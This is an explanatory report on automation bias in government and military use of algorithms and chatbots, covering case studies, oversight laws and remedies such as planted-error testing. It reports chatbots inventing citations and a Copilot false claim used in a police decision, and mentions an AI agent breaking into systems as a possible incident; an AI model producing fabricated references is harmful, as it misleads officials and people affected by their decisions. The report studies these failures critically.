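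AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* describes the software as part of a wider protocol that about 750 people use every day. Professionals make the final decision, but their evaluation matches the algorithm's in the great majority of cases. Some of that agreement may improve decisions. *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022) found in experiments that people predicted reoffending more accurately with an algorithm's help. In follow-up discussions, professionals did not want a fully automated system, but valued the software for training and for checking difficult cases.

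### American officials who did override

Evidence from the United States shows that officials can resist an algorithm's score, which may make their decisions better or worse. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied staff who answered calls about possible child abuse and decided which to investigate. Their software displayed a score estimating the risk to the child, but for a time a fault made it display some wrong scores. The researchers could later calculate the correct scores and compare them with the ones staff had seen.

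Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They did not know about the fault, so they must have noticed something in the calls or records that did not fit. This is better evidence than an override rate because the researchers knew which scores were wrong. It also suggests that these staff differed from the Polish clerks because they had information the software had not used and their organisation let them act on it.

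Judges have also resisted risk scores, though there is less evidence that their resistance helped. In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar, found in 2018 that the requirement had increased releases only slightly, and that the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Some judges may have known facts that the score omitted. Others may have feared bad publicity if someone they released committed a crime, which is a reason to detain even people whom the score correctly classes as safe.

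An American judge has the authority to ignore an algorithm's score, and voters may blame her for a release but rarely for a detention. A Polish clerk, by contrast, had to worry about a supervisor. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which accountability to others reduced automation bias. But while people who have to justify every decision have a reason to check the recommendations, those who have to justify only their overrides have a reason to accept every one.

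### The Dutch and Australian benefits scandals

In two of the best-known failures of government automation, most of the harm came from rules that would have hurt people even if every official had doubted the software. Both cases are often cited as examples of officials trusting a computer too much.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, spread people's annual income from tax records evenly over the year and compared it with the income they had reported while receiving benefits. For example, a student might have earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$26,000 in total, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half. Spread over 26 fortnights, that income would come to A$1,000 a fortnight, so the student would appear to have hidden that amount each fortnight while on benefits. The government would demand money back unless the student could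 prove otherwise.

Before Robodebt, officials usually investigated such a discrepancy, for example by asking the employer for pay records. The scheme transferred that work to the people accused and raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 of them. Because nobody checked each debt, an error could go uncaught even if no official believed the calculation.

The royal commission on Australia's Robodebt scheme reported in July 2023 and called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income to calculate debts would require a change in the law. Some front-line staff also warned that the debts were wrong. These findings support the view that ministers and senior officials chose a policy without adequate checks, rather than the view that case officers were too trusting. Training those officers to be sceptical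 would not have stopped the debt letters.

The Dutch case is harder to classify, because people did review the software's output. The tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and often demanded that they repay all their childcare benefits because of a small mistake, such as a missing signature. From 2013 it used an algorithm to select applications for review, partly based on whether the applicant was a Dutch national. According to a 2021 Amnesty International report, the officials who reviewed these applications received no information about why the software had given each one a high score.

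Those officials may have assumed that a high score meant fraud. But a parent who had forgotten a signature really had made a mistake, so an official who recorded it did not accept a false recommendation. The injustice was taking back a whole year's money because of that mistake. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 blamed the harsh rules and the way officials applied them, and criticised ministers, parliament and the courts. Its findings also suggest that policy was more to blame than individual over-reliance. The government resigned in January 2021.

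The Dutch Data Protection Authority separately found that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. That finding concerns the software's design and who came under suspicion, not whether the reviewing officials relied too much on the score. Testing that would require comparing how they treated similar files with high and low scores.

Reviewing only the selected files could have made the software seem better than it was. Suppose 60% of all applications contain a small mistake and the software selects files at random. Reviewers will find mistakes in about 60% of the files they receive, and may conclude that the software is good at finding suspicious parents. To discover that the software was useless, they would also have to review files it had not selected. Their trust would be a reasonable response to misleading evidence, for which the organisation would be responsible.

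### Invented citations in government documents

Chatbots have given officials a new kind of error to accept. They can produce a reference with a plausible title, author and journal for a study that does not exist. In 2025 and early 2026, invented material turned up in documents from several governments:

- In Norway, the city of Tromsø admitted that staff had used AI in a report on closing schools, which cited sources that did not exist.
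- In the United States, the news organisation NOTUS found seven non-existent studies among the references of a presidential commission's report on children's health. The White House blamed formatting problems.
- In Australia, the consulting firm Deloitte partly refunded the government for a report costing about A$440,000. It contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a judgment in a Robodebt case, and Deloitte disclosed that it had used generative AI.
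- In Canada, an education plan for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador contained at least 15 references to works that nobody could find.
- In Britain, the chief constable of West Midlands Police told MPs in January 2026 that Microsoft's Copilot had produced a false claim in a report on football supporters. The report mentioned a match that had never taken place, and the force had used it to support a ban on visiting fans.

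The evidence of AI use is strongest in the Norwegian, Australian and British cases, because those responsible acknowledged using it. For the American and Canadian documents, the main evidence is the invented references, although some web addresses in the American report also contained a marker typical of ChatGPT.

These errors fit Jovchevski and colleagues' definition of automation bias better than many battlefield cases do, because nobody was under fire and a trained official could have looked up a reference in a minute or two. The football report is the most serious example, because the police used it in a decision that restricted people's freedom. In the other cases, the recommendations might have been the same with genuine references, so the errors' effect is uncertain.

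Different people failed to check in each case. Deloitte's staff relied on the chatbot, but the Australian officials who accepted the report relied on Deloitte, much as the American commanders relied on an analyst's report about the Chinese ship. Officials who pay a well-known firm for research may reasonably expect it to check its references. The mistake was still easy to catch, and an academic at the University of Sydney caught it after the report was published.

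A list of scandals can't show which country's officials check algorithmic advice least. It leaves out reports whose authors caught the errors and reports whose errors nobody has noticed. Countries where governments publish more documents and journalists examine them closely will probably have more scandals, even if their officials are more careful.

Trials of chatbots in government have usually measured time saved and satisfaction instead of how well staff check the output. Britain's Department for Business and Trade came somewhat closer to measuring this when it tested Copilot with about 1,000 staff in late 2024. Around a fifth of the users surveyed said they had noticed invented statements, and about twice as many said they had not. The result is hard to interpret because people can't report invented statements they missed. A fifth would report one if half the users received one and two-fifths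 of those noticed it, but also if a quarter received one and four-fifths of those noticed it.

Citations would allow a better comparison between countries, because whether a study exists doesn't depend on the reader's culture. Researchers could give officials in several countries the same draft report in their own language, with 20 references, four of them invented, and ask them to prepare it for publication. The share of invented references that remained would directly measure the errors officials accepted.

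## Rules and countermeasures

Most laws on government AI require a person, in some cases a trained one, to review the software's recommendation, but they do not require that person to catch any particular share of its errors. An agency could test how many invented references its officials catch by planting some in a draft.

### What civil laws require

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who receives benefits or asylum, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or reject its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware that they may rely on it too much.

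Agencies and firms that use a high-risk system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing and border control. Separate confirmation matters because a second checker who sees the first one's approval may go along with it.

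In 2026 the EU postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses such as policing and benefits, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 will not cover software that recommends targets for air strikes.

An older EU law already limits decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A decision may therefore count as automated even if a clerk signs it. By the same reasoning, an office might struggle to show that its staff had made the decisions if they changed fewer than 1% of recommendations, as staff at Polish job centres did.

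Rules elsewhere resemble the AI Act in what they leave unmeasured:

| Rule | A human? | A competent human? | A measured result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems | Yes: competence, training and authority | Accuracy of the system, not of its overseers |
| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Yes, for final decisions at the two higher of four impact levels | Yes: staff need training to review the system | Tests of the system, not of its reviewers |
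| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Yes, for "high-impact" AI | Not spelled out in the act | No |
| United States, 2025 White House memorandum M-25-21 | Yes, for high-impact uses by federal agencies | Yes: training and assessment of operators | Tests of the system, but no required rate of catching errors |

Of the four rules, the American requirement to assess operators comes closest to requiring a measured result. An agency could meet it by planting errors and counting how many its staff catch, but it might try to use a short quiz instead. All four rules make exceptions for defence or national security.

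### Does human review protect anyone?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). His argument has three steps:

1. The policies allow governments to use risky software on condition that a person oversees it.
2. Research shows that people are generally unable to provide the oversight that the policies expect of them.
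3. The condition therefore makes faulty software look acceptable without making it safe, and lets agencies and software companies shift the blame to front-line staff.

In a hypothetical example, an agency buys software that is wrong on 50 of 1,000 claims, and its reviewers catch 15 of the errors, leaving 35. The minister can truthfully tell parliament that a human checks every claim, but the agency's decisions have improved only if officials working without the software would have made more than 35 errors.

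The second step is the most open to challenge. American child-protection staff noticed wrong risk scores, which shows that oversight can work when people have information that the software lacks. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, payment and feedback also made people better at rejecting a chatbot's wrong answers. An agency can therefore design oversight well or badly, and can test it. Removing it would also leave nobody to notice an obvious mistake in a claimant's file.

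Green would accept much of this. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public and its representatives review the proposal. But when there is no such evidence, existing rules mostly let the agency go ahead once it has appointed a reviewer, whereas Green would make it wait. His position is stronger for routine benefits claims, because the agency can easily test its reviewers on old files. It is harder to apply to a new air-defence system in wartime, when waiting may also lead to deaths.

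*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), by Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, argues that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias is difficult to enforce. If a benefits officer accepts a wrong score, the mistake does not prove that she was unaware of automation bias, because people who know about it still make such errors. A regulator can more easily check whether the manufacturer warned her, so a paragraph in the manual might be enough to comply.

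Laux and Ruschemeier also object that Article 14 puts this duty on the manufacturer, although the causes of automation bias often lie in the workplace, for example in an officer's workload, which the manufacturer does not set. They question whether the law should require only awareness instead of regulating the risk itself. They propose that the technical standards used to show compliance with the Act refer to current research on automation bias, and that both manufacturers and users of the software be accountable.

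### Rules for armed forces

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, has no legal force. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues, but China and Russia were not among them. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and can "mitigate the risk of automation bias". It does not call for evidence that the training works.

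A United Nations group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons for years. Its May 2025 draft called for measures "to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", as Kahn and colleagues report. The December draft, GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", training for operators and commanders, and realistic simulations of how the weapons would be used. Such simulations could measure how often crews accept wrong labels if they tested the crews as well as the machine.

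The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026, according to a UN transcript. The report contains elements for an international instrument but leaves open whether that instrument would be binding. Its wording can also be interpreted in different ways. Greece preferred an earlier version of one paragraph but told the meeting it could accept "control and human judgment" because the text made clear that humans would exercise the control. Turkey stated for the record that such phrases set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control of a weapon. Two governments could therefore accept the same text but require very different amounts of checking from their operators.

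In November 2026, the report went to a conference of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the group works. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had urged governments to begin a year of negotiations on a binding protocol. More than 100 states wanted a treaty, but decisions under the convention require consensus. Russia obstructed the talks and the United States did not support binding rules, according to the Guardian, as cited by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua.

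The conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross called this a missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

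Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons might leave out much of the problem of automation bias. Human Rights Watch defines these weapons as those that select and attack targets based on sensor data rather than human input. A treaty with this definition would not cover the decisions people make when software such as Maven recommends targets and they choose whether to strike. Automation bias can affect any of these decisions.

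The main American rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, has a similar gap because it covers weapons and largely excludes software that only proposes targets. The 2023 version requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. It also requires realistic testing, adequate training and controls that trained operators can readily understand, and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before the armed forces use them.

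The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 states that the risks of adopting AI too slowly outweigh those of using imperfect systems. The strategy does not repeal the directive, but it gives commanders a reason to introduce new software before anyone has measured how their staff use it. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials in September that the department had put adoption ahead of effective governance, and that this may have led to faulty operations.

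### Changing when and how advice appears

If awareness is hard to enforce, an agency can instead change the interface its staff use. For example, it can require staff to record their own judgement before they see the software's. In the Spanish experiment by Agudo and colleagues, wrong advice misled people more when they saw it before judging the defendant.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways to reduce over-reliance on an AI's suggestions. Its 199 American online participants chose ingredients to replace to make meals healthier. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to click a button to see it. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance more than showing the suggestion with an explanation. But people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the benefit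 was larger among people who enjoy thinking hard. If an office required staff to decide before seeing a recommendation, the busiest might enter an arbitrary answer just to reach it.

Software can also display a confidence level for each recommendation. Automation bias tends to increase when users do not get this information, according to research summarised by Jovchevski and colleagues. It also tends to increase when software recommends a specific action instead of only helping to analyse the situation. For example, displaying the evidence about a radar track might lead to fewer errors than displaying "engage".

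McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested confidence displays with 30 instructor pilots in an American flight simulator, where an aid advised them how to respond to ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw continuously updated information about the aid's confidence had fewer stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work.

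This remedy works only if the software can identify when it is likely to be wrong. At Minab, where the targeting database still listed a school as a military site, software could have reported high confidence because the records were consistent. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found, in an experiment on predicting people's incomes, that confidence scores helped people decide when to trust the AI but did not make their final decisions more accurate. If the software tends to be wrong on the same cases that people find difficult, a low-confidence warning leaves people with nothing better to rely on.

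Explaining an AI's recommendations can backfire. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 online participants classify prices with the help of an AI, and showed some of them which features of the item had influenced its recommendation. The explanations made the AI seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent also considered it more competent and assigned it more responsibility, and both of these were associated with more cases of giving up a right answer for a wrong recommendation. Apart from these two effects, people who found the AI more transparent were less likely to make such errors.

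The overall effect is the sum of these influences:

total effect = direct effect + effect through trust + effect through responsibility

Suppose explanations directly prevent 10 errors per 100 wrong recommendations, but cause 7 by increasing trust and 5 by weakening users' sense of responsibility. The net effect is 2 more errors per 100 wrong recommendations. A developer who asked users only whether the system seemed transparent would still consider the explanations a success.

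Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned the explanations, but not people's trust or sense of responsibility, so people who trusted the AI may have made more errors for another reason, such as knowing less about prices. The task also involved repeated decisions with little at stake for the participant, and the same balance of effects may not hold for someone approving a strike. Still, the study suggests that explanations should help people find mistakes, and that the screen should make clear who is responsible for the decision.

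Jovchevski and colleagues propose two tools to discourage users from automatically accepting a system's recommendations. "Reflection machines" prompt users to reconsider their decision, while "defeaters" give them reasons to doubt the recommendation. An official about to approve a high-risk score might have to say what evidence would change her mind, or might be told that the system has little data on people like the applicant. The warning about data is more useful because it contains information about the case. If every file came with the same question, staff could soon learn to click past it.

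### Training, accountability and planted errors

In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested American students in simulated flights. Teaching students about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This makes sense because someone who remembers the training can double-check a recommendation on the screen, but nothing prompts a check when the software gives no alert. Two-person crews made as many errors of both types as people working alone, so a second person offers little protection if both watch the same screen.

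Letting people experience an aid's failures may work better than describing them. In Germany, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 participants manage a simulated industrial process with a diagnostic aid. Participants who had seen the aid fail occasionally during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had not, but they still did not check everything they should have. The experiment was small and offers stronger evidence about checking than about the errors checking is meant to prevent.

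West Point's lessons on AI are a different remedy, but Kahn and colleagues' study of its cadets can't show whether the lessons reduced errors. An army could test whether training reduces errors by giving half its operators an extra hour of practice with simulated failures and the other half an extra hour of ordinary practice, then showing both groups the same wrong labels some months later. The delay matters because caution may fade once operators return to a system that is nearly always right.

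In another experiment with American students, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that accountability also reduced errors and automation bias when students were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Students accountable for other parts of the task, such as their speed, did not get the same benefit. A headquarters that judges its analysts by the number of targets they process may therefore lose the benefit of holding them accountable.

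Telling people that they would be accountable had a weaker effect among professionals. In a 1998 study of American airline pilots by Mosier and colleagues, it did not clearly reduce errors, perhaps because pilots already know that their mistakes can kill them. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did make fewer errors, but this may be because careful people are more likely to say that they feel accountable.

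Planted errors can train staff and measure how well they check. Many airports use this method with X-ray screeners. Software inserts the image of a weapon into the scan of a real bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. A ministry could plant errors in its files and tell staff afterwards in the same way.

If staff caught 70% of 200 planted errors, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, small enough to reveal a serious problem. The ministry would also have to count how often staff rejected correct recommendations. A workable rule might require staff to catch at least 80% of planted errors while rejecting no more than 5% of correct recommendations. Nobody has shown that these are the right limits, and they should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

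Testing staff often with planted errors can also make them look more careful than they are. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had American volunteers search pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when one picture in 100 did. An office that plants an error in every tenth file may therefore overestimate how many rare, real errors its staff will catch. If it planted one per 200 files, it would need 40,000 files to collect 200 tests. A large benefits agency could process that many in a few weeks, but a single air-defence crew would need a simulator to see that many cases.

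### Carrying a remedy to another country

Nearly all these trials took place in one country, so they can't show whether a remedy works equally well in another:

| Remedy | Where tested | What might differ elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement before advice | Spain, United States | Willingness to reconsider a recorded answer |
| Confidence display | United States | Meaning of words such as "probably" |
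| Training on failures | Germany, United States | Prior experience with the software |
| Accountability | United States | What superiors reward and punish |
| Explanations | Germany (Schemmer and colleagues' type of task was also run online) | Trust in the software and familiarity with the task |

The table's entry for explanations is the least certain. Matschak and colleagues and Schemmer and colleagues recruited participants online. Several of the researchers work in Germany, but it is not established that the participants live there. Planted errors are not in the table because the picture-search experiment involved no automated advice.

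Accountability is probably the hardest remedy to transfer between countries. The American students had to answer for the quality of their decisions, whereas Polish clerks feared trouble if someone questioned an override. Adding to that fear would make clerks accept more recommendations, including wrong ones. A government trying to reproduce the American result would first have to find out what its own staff expect to be punished for.

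The effect of a confidence display depends on language. Rathi and colleagues' experiment suggests that a translated "probably" may not make Japanese users as cautious as English-speaking ones. A percentage might work better across languages, but a ministry would still have to test whether its staff understand it.

The size of an effect may also depend on the starting error rate. A remedy that cuts the commission-error rate from 40% to 20% in one country can't cut it by 20 points in a country where it is already 10%. It might halve that rate to 5%, or do nothing because the remaining errors are too hard to spot. The safest course is therefore for each ministry to repeat the test on its own staff. It can try the remedy on half of them, plant the same errors in everyone's files, and keep the remedy only if that half makes fewer commission errors.

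### Sharing tests and warnings between states

Allies that operate the same system can compare such results directly. If Patriot crews from several countries took the same simulator test, errors that all of them missed would suggest a fault in the display, while errors that only one country's crews missed would suggest a problem with its training or orders.

Rivals have less reason to be open. A government that revealed how often its crews accept a false "friendly" label would help an enemy decide whether to fake one. But rivals could exchange test methods, or warn each other about types of failure, without revealing their own error rates.

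In a speech on 10 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing a model before its release measures its error rate but not how often analysts will believe it.

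The United States and China agreed in September to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet described in *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (Khaleej Times, 2026). They also created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", whose name uses the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz reported that it would meet by November in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

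The two sides still had to decide what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country could trigger a warning. He said both governments would first need to make their AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

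The false report about the Chinese cargo ship fits neither example well, because the danger came from people who believed a chatbot's mistake, not from an attack by an AI agent. To cover such cases, the threshold would have to include military action based on faulty AI output. Each armed force would also have to record where AI contributed to its intelligence, or it might not recognise that AI was involved in an incident.

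A channel is also of limited use for denying an attack, because an attacker would deny it too. Suppose an innocent rival always denies an attack and a guilty one denies it 95% of the time. A commander who put the chance of an attack at 50% before the denial would still put it at 49% afterwards. An early warning that one's own system has malfunctioned, with details the other side can check, would be more convincing.

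Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. It is unclear how far the promise extends, because the first part covers any military decision while the second is limited to major actions. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* adds that Bessent had earlier met Vice Premier He Lifeng to arrange for the two countries to notify each other of AI threats.

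The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes a more general aim, that AI should always remain under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government had explained by 28 November how the military pledge would work. As Bessent described it, the pledge requires a human but doesn't specify what that person has to check, so the American commanders who prepared to board the Chinese ship would have complied with it.
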